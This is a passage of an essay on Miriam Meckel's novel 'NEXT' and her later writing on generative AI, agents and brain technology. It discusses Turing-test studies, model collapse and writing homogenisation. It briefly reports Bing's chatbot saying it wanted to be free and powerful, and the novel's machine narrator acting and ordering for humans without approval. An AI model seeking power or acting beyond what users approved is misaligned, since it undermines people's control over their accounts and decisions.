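This is a good reply to people who demand such a return, but Meckel fears predictable people, not inscrutable machines. The computer scientist Klaus Haefner expressed the older fear in the 1987 debate, saying that people had been able to live with unpredictable humans but that an unpredictable computer was dangerous. The long history of opaque programs therefore does not show that Meckel's worry is old or mistaken.

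Passig accepts that an old problem can still be harmful. She writes, with some irony, that we may already be the thoroughly indoctrinated products of this development and no longer able to recognise the problem. This idea is very close to Meckel's "world short-sightedness" and has the same weakness, because people who had lost the ability to notice a problem could not find out by looking that they had lost it.

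Passig then compares recommender systems with a bookseller. The bookseller can give a reason for recommending a novel, but nobody knows how closely it matches what went on in her head, because her brain is a black box even to her. Passig therefore asks critics to hold software to no stricter a standard than brains, or general anaesthetics, which doctors use without knowing exactly how they work. People who defend human judgment because it is transparent need to answer this argument. Meckel does not need to, since she defends chance and surprise, which a bookseller who cannot explain her choices may be better at providing.

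The comparison also leaves out scale. A bookseller with bad taste misleads one neighbourhood, but Facebook had 800 million members in September 2011, according to Peters. Passig herself explains why scale matters. A customer can leave a bad bank, but Germans cannot choose another Schufa, the country's credit-rating agency, and prisoners cannot choose which software assesses their risk of reoffending. The errors also affect people one at a time, so the victims do not see that their cases share a cause, as they would after a plane crash. Companies therefore have less reason to reduce such errors.

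Passig writes that if Spotify plays someone a genre they dislike for long enough, they may get over their dislike, and the bad recommendation becomes a good one. This supports Meckel's suspicion that software shapes the people it is meant to predict. But the listener also ends up enjoying something new, which is not supposed to happen in Meckel's "time loop".

Mahnke makes a different objection, that critics treat the user as a passive victim. She cites a patent for a personalised news service in which even skipping an item counts as feedback, and she wants users to question their own clicking. Meckel would agree with much of this, since she too blames habit. But users can promote only items the software has already listed, so the two do not have equal influence.

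People who laughed at these fears also made mistakes, and Passig reports one. In a 2012 book with Sascha Lobo, she quoted the novelist Wolfgang Herrndorf's prediction that no computer would challenge a strong amateur at the board game Go during his lifetime or for a hundred years afterwards, but the program AlphaGo beat a professional in 2015.

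## What did the book foresee, and how do its ideas return in Meckel's later writing on AI?

Herrndorf's forecast about Go failed within about three years. Four ideas in "NEXT" can also be tested against the present: machines write text that readers take for human, software acts for people without their approval, chance and originality disappear, and people give up control of things they do not understand.

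Meckel kept returning to these ideas. The title of *Wir verschwinden* ("We Are Disappearing", 2013) echoes the novel's "future without us". In *Mein Kopf gehört mir* ("My Head Belongs to Me", 2018) she turned to technologies that reach into the brain. In *Alles überall auf einmal* ("Everything Everywhere All at Once", 2024) she and the social scientist Léa Steinacker wrote about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In 2018 they had founded ada Learning, a training programme in skills for the future, and Meckel was its chief executive when the 2024 book came out. She therefore had a business interest in one of the book's main conclusions, that people should learn to use AI.

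### Text that passes for human

The narrator of "NEXT" remembers the sublime moment when readers could no longer tell its stories from human ones. Thirteen years later, in *Alles überall auf einmal*, Meckel and Steinacker describe much the same situation as ordinary fact, writing that we often have hardly any chance of knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Mistakes sometimes reveal the machine, and so does excellence, since no person can write a poem in the style of Heinrich Heine on almost any subject within seconds. In *KI und Journalismus*, Junge (2026) also finds human and machine texts increasingly hard to tell apart, while discussing how the Berlin newspaper *taz* wants to handle AI.

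How well readers recognize machine writing depends a good deal on who they are. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then pick the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer found almost the opposite with longer texts. They hired people to judge 300 English non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five frequent users got one article wrong, while people with little experience did about as well as guessing. Practice evidently helped, though newer models may be harder to catch. The narrator's "clueless"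 readers sound like the inexperienced group.

The storytelling scene can be judged against the prediction that Alan Turing, who invented the test, made in 1950. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This was specific enough to be proved wrong, and the date was wrong. A questioner who is right 70% of the time still does better than chance, so Turing predicted less than Meckel and Steinacker suggest when they take him to mean that we would become unable to tell computers from ourselves.

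Meckel's scene gives no date and no way to test it, and the narrator declines to explain its method. It is a satirical image that later events happen to resemble. The resemblance is close in one detail, because language models, like the narrator, learned to tell stories from human writing. Meckel and Steinacker write that GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series, was trained on about 7,000 books.

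### Calculators and language models

NEXT resembles Meckel's later writing much less in its account of how the machines work. The narrator stands for "deterministic calculability" and regards uncertainty as something humans introduced. Meckel and Steinacker, by contrast, call language models "gigantic probabilistic helpers". In their example, if the sentence "I like to drink coffee with milk" appears millions of times online, the model calculates that "milk" very probably follows "I like to drink coffee with".

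The software still has to choose a word. Suppose the model gives "milk" a probability of 70%, "sugar" 20% and "oat milk" 10%. The software could always take the most likely word, but chatbots usually draw at random according to the probabilities, so about one answer in ten has oat milk. A developer can also raise the odds of the most likely word before the draw. Squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives milk 91%, sugar 7% and oat milk 2%. The determinists, the narrator's own faction, would have disapproved of both draws because both involve chance.

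The narrator's power also depends on data about one person, from shoe size to till receipts. A language model can write a convincing story for a reader it has no data about, because it has learned patterns from the writing of huge numbers of other people. Meckel's claim of *Berechenbarkeit* (calculability) was about individuals, whereas people were surprised by how calculable language is when ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

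The first popular chatbots were also not very good at calculating. Meckel and Steinacker asked them how long 9,600 office workers would need to answer 175 billion questions at one minute each. GPT-3.5 gave 0.0264 weeks, less than four and a half hours. An early GPT-4 gave nearly 35 years, which assumed that everyone worked day and night. A later version gave about 152 years, which assumed eight-hour days and 250 working days a year. Their book's claim that such models cannot really do arithmetic is now out of date, but these early chatbots were very different from the infallible calculators in "NEXT".

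The narrator of "NEXT" also wants power. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sounded similar in 2023 when it told the journalist Kevin Roose that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free and powerful. Meckel and Steinacker treat this as imitation. They argue that strange answers are no surprise if a model learns from chats on sites like Reddit, and that a chatbot that declares its love does not know what love is. They attribute the fear of machines with their own goals to others, quoting the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's remark that humanity is only a passing phase in the development of intelligence. Although imitation explains where the chatbot's words came from, it doesn't show what a system imitating such a character would do with access to someone's bank account.

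### Surprise and sameness

In 2011 Meckel worried about what people choose, because recommendations kept serving them more of the same. In her later writing, she worries about what people and machines produce. A section of the 2024 book describes "Textinzest" (text incest) as leading to a culture of derivatives. In *We must never humanise AI*, a 2025 interview with Fischer De Santi, she explains that if AI learns only from AI-generated content, it creates an "echo chamber" and may collapse. The machine is then caught in the "time loop" that her *Spiegel* essay described for users.

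In the coffee example, suppose a second model learns from ten sentences that the first one produced. The chance that none of them mentions oat milk is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If that happens, the second model cannot produce "oat milk", and neither can any model that learns only from it. Researchers call this model collapse. Meckel also calls it "catastrophic forgetting", but that term usually refers to a network losing an old skill while learning a new one. Her argument also depends largely on the word "only", since new human sentences would bring the oat milk back.

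The evidence for sameness is better among people who write with AI. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics, some with AI suggestions and some without. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more Western in style. In a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories. Readers rated the stories more highly when the writer could get ideas from a language model, but those stories resembled each other more.

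Each writer in that experiment had a good reason to accept help, and the loss appeared only across the whole collection. Meckel similarly argues that the individual convenience of recommendations adds up to a collective loss. But in 2011 she feared that personalisation would give everyone a different picture of the world, whereas these writers' work became more alike.

The algorithms in the novel want to be independent of people, but in the interview with Fischer De Santi, Meckel finds it "nice to think" that AI needs humans for original data. She adds that revolutionary ideas take courage, leaps and error, and that only humans are capable of them. This may still hold for new styles of art, her own example, but it already looks too strong as a claim about ideas in general, because AI systems now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

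### Shopping without asking

On the first page of "NEXT", the algorithm orders what its human user needs without asking. Meckel returns to this idea in *Mein Kopf gehört mir*, predicting that the refrigerator will decide when to reorder fruit and vegetables, the washing machine will run when electricity is cheapest, and the self-driving car will choose the fastest route. She grants that these changes make life easier, but calls them the first steps towards an "Entmündigung des Denkens". *Entmündigung* was the German legal term for declaring an adult unfit to manage their own affairs.

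That is a strong word for a washing machine that waits for the cheap tariff, because its owner has made the decision and left only the timing to the machine. Her worry makes more sense where the owner did not choose the criterion or cannot find out what it is, for example if a refrigerator reorders from whichever shop pays its manufacturer.

By 2025 Meckel no longer sounded alarmed. She told Fischer De Santi that AI agents will book trips, shop online and manage projects, and that she expected this kind of collaboration to "permeate everything". She said all the major technology companies were already working on agents, and some start-ups had only a handful of employees, each in charge of a team of agents. Hergersberg (2026), introducing an interview with the computer scientist Krishna Gummadi in *Die Grundlagen der KI-Systeme sind wackelig* ("The Foundations of AI Systems Are Shaky"), called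 agents astonishingly good at tasks such as communication and programming.

An AI agent that shops for its user comes close to the novel's image. But the user decides which accounts it may use, whereas the narrator treats a single permission as binding on a person and all their descendants. The likely failures are also more ordinary than a seizure of power. Gummadi explains to Hergersberg that language models overcame some of their limits by using other programs, such as search engines and calculators, and that they now use hundreds of them. One of the interview's headings is a question about what happens if such a tool gives the chatbot nonsense. An agent misled in this way might complete a purchase correctly but buy the wrong thing, without any plan to harm anyone.

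A less noticed scene in Meckel's novel fits AI agents better. Users pick a pattern of behaviour for their avatar, a digital stand-in that acts for them, after reading a short summary that the algorithms have written. They take the summary for an operating manual for their "extended self". The narrator finds this funny because the model behind the text is complicated, and the text merely satisfies their wish to feel in control. Anyone who approves an agent's plan from a three-line summary is in a similar position. Meckel did not predict AI agents, but she described a weakness in the usual safeguard of asking the user first.

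### Who has the final say?

In April 2017, in Boston, Meckel tried an app-controlled device that sends a weak current into the brain through two electrodes and is supposed to make the user more energetic or more relaxed. She vomited several times and could neither eat nor sleep for 36 hours. When she got home to Berlin days later, her wife noticed that her face looked dented where the front electrode had been. Meckel concluded that the brain is still largely a mystery and "unberechenbar" (unpredictable), whereas the algorithm in "NEXT" had told its human "du bist berechenbar" (you are predictable).

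She still fears that interfaces between brains and computers will turn the brain into an open book. The two ideas are compatible, because reading a signal is easier than predicting a mind. She reports that people can already move a robot arm by thought, which doesn't require a computer to predict what they will think tomorrow.

Money is a new theme in Meckel's 2018 writing. The narrator of "NEXT" talks of humanity as one defeated species, but Meckel now divides people into those who can pay and those who can't. Under "neurocapitalism", her name for an economy in which life chances depend on mental performance, a connection to the brain-data cloud might cost 299 euros a month and leave a "brain precariat" behind. In response, she calls for a right to mental self-determination, adapting the 1970s abortion-rights slogan "my belly belongs to me", and insists that nobody should have to opt for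 enhancement.

Meckel would still let people enhance their own brains if they want to ("So viel Freiheit darf sein", that much freedom is allowed). New Books in German's *Own Your Mind* (2018), a short review, reports that she finds performance-enhancing brain chips "abhorrent", which is stronger than the wording in her introduction. Her compromise is hard to reconcile with her own claim that comfortable technologies win in the end and that those who resist get left behind, like the "digital refusers" in the novel. If so, each person's freedom to enhance puts pressure on everyone else, and a right to decline may offer little protection in a job interview.

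The tone changed with the 2024 book. Its publisher, which had advertised a "future without us" in 2011, now assured readers that they need not fear being abolished. Meckel and Steinacker retell a 1931 story by David H. Keller in which a mad entrepreneur has 500 graduates read for five years and then keeps their brains in nutrient solution as a "cerebral library". The last human in "NEXT" feared he had become something similar. Meckel and Steinacker call the story a horror scenario, but they also describe generative AI as the new cerebral library, one that needs no brains. They ask, hopefully, what would happen if AI understood us better than we understand ourselves. The algorithm in "NEXT" had already boasted that it knew what its human felt and needed "even better than you yourself".

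Meckel moved from warning about AI towards using it well, though she kept some of the warning. Meckel and Steinacker think the same technology could bring prosperity or a twilight of democracy, and that people might surrender their autonomy to the machines "and their operators". In the novel's opening chapters, by contrast, nobody owns the narrator or profits from it. The later book also covers the human labour behind the machines, such as the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid two dollars an hour to weed out violent, sexist and racist content. Meckel's explanation of why people are at risk has changed least. The novel's narrator blamed humanity's end on ignorance, and in 2024 Meckel and Steinacker still think that ignorance makes people vulnerable, but that people now have time to do something about it.

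Meckel therefore argues that knowledge of AI must not stay within "a few elite circles". That is an argument for teaching it in every school, although ada Learning itself offers further training. She wants people to practise with these systems and learn roughly what they do and where they are useful. Meckel and Steinacker want companies to use AI to strengthen workers, and want humans to remain central to how a company creates value. Meckel uses AI for research, to structure ideas and as a sparring partner.

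On law, she told Fischer De Santi that humans should always have the final say. Her example of what to avoid was Elon Musk's "Department of Government Efficiency", which by her account asked millions of American civil servants by email to justify their jobs, then had AI evaluate whether to keep them. She thinks many legal systems, including Switzerland's, already guarantee a human decision. That overstates Swiss data protection law, which lets people request human review of an automated decision, with some exceptions.

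If Meckel could write one global rule, it would be that AI must never decide what AI is permitted to decide about. For an agent, this could mean that it may spend money from an account its user has connected but may not connect another account itself. The rule fits awkwardly with her claim, in the same answer, that AI is "just a tool". A hammer doesn't need such a rule because it makes no decisions, and the narrator of "NEXT" makes fun of people who thought it was a tool. Meckel partly concedes the point by adding that tools also shape the people who use them.

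Her rule would not have saved the people in her novel either. The narrator says they took the decisive steps themselves and handed over the "virtual joystick" without understanding what it controlled.
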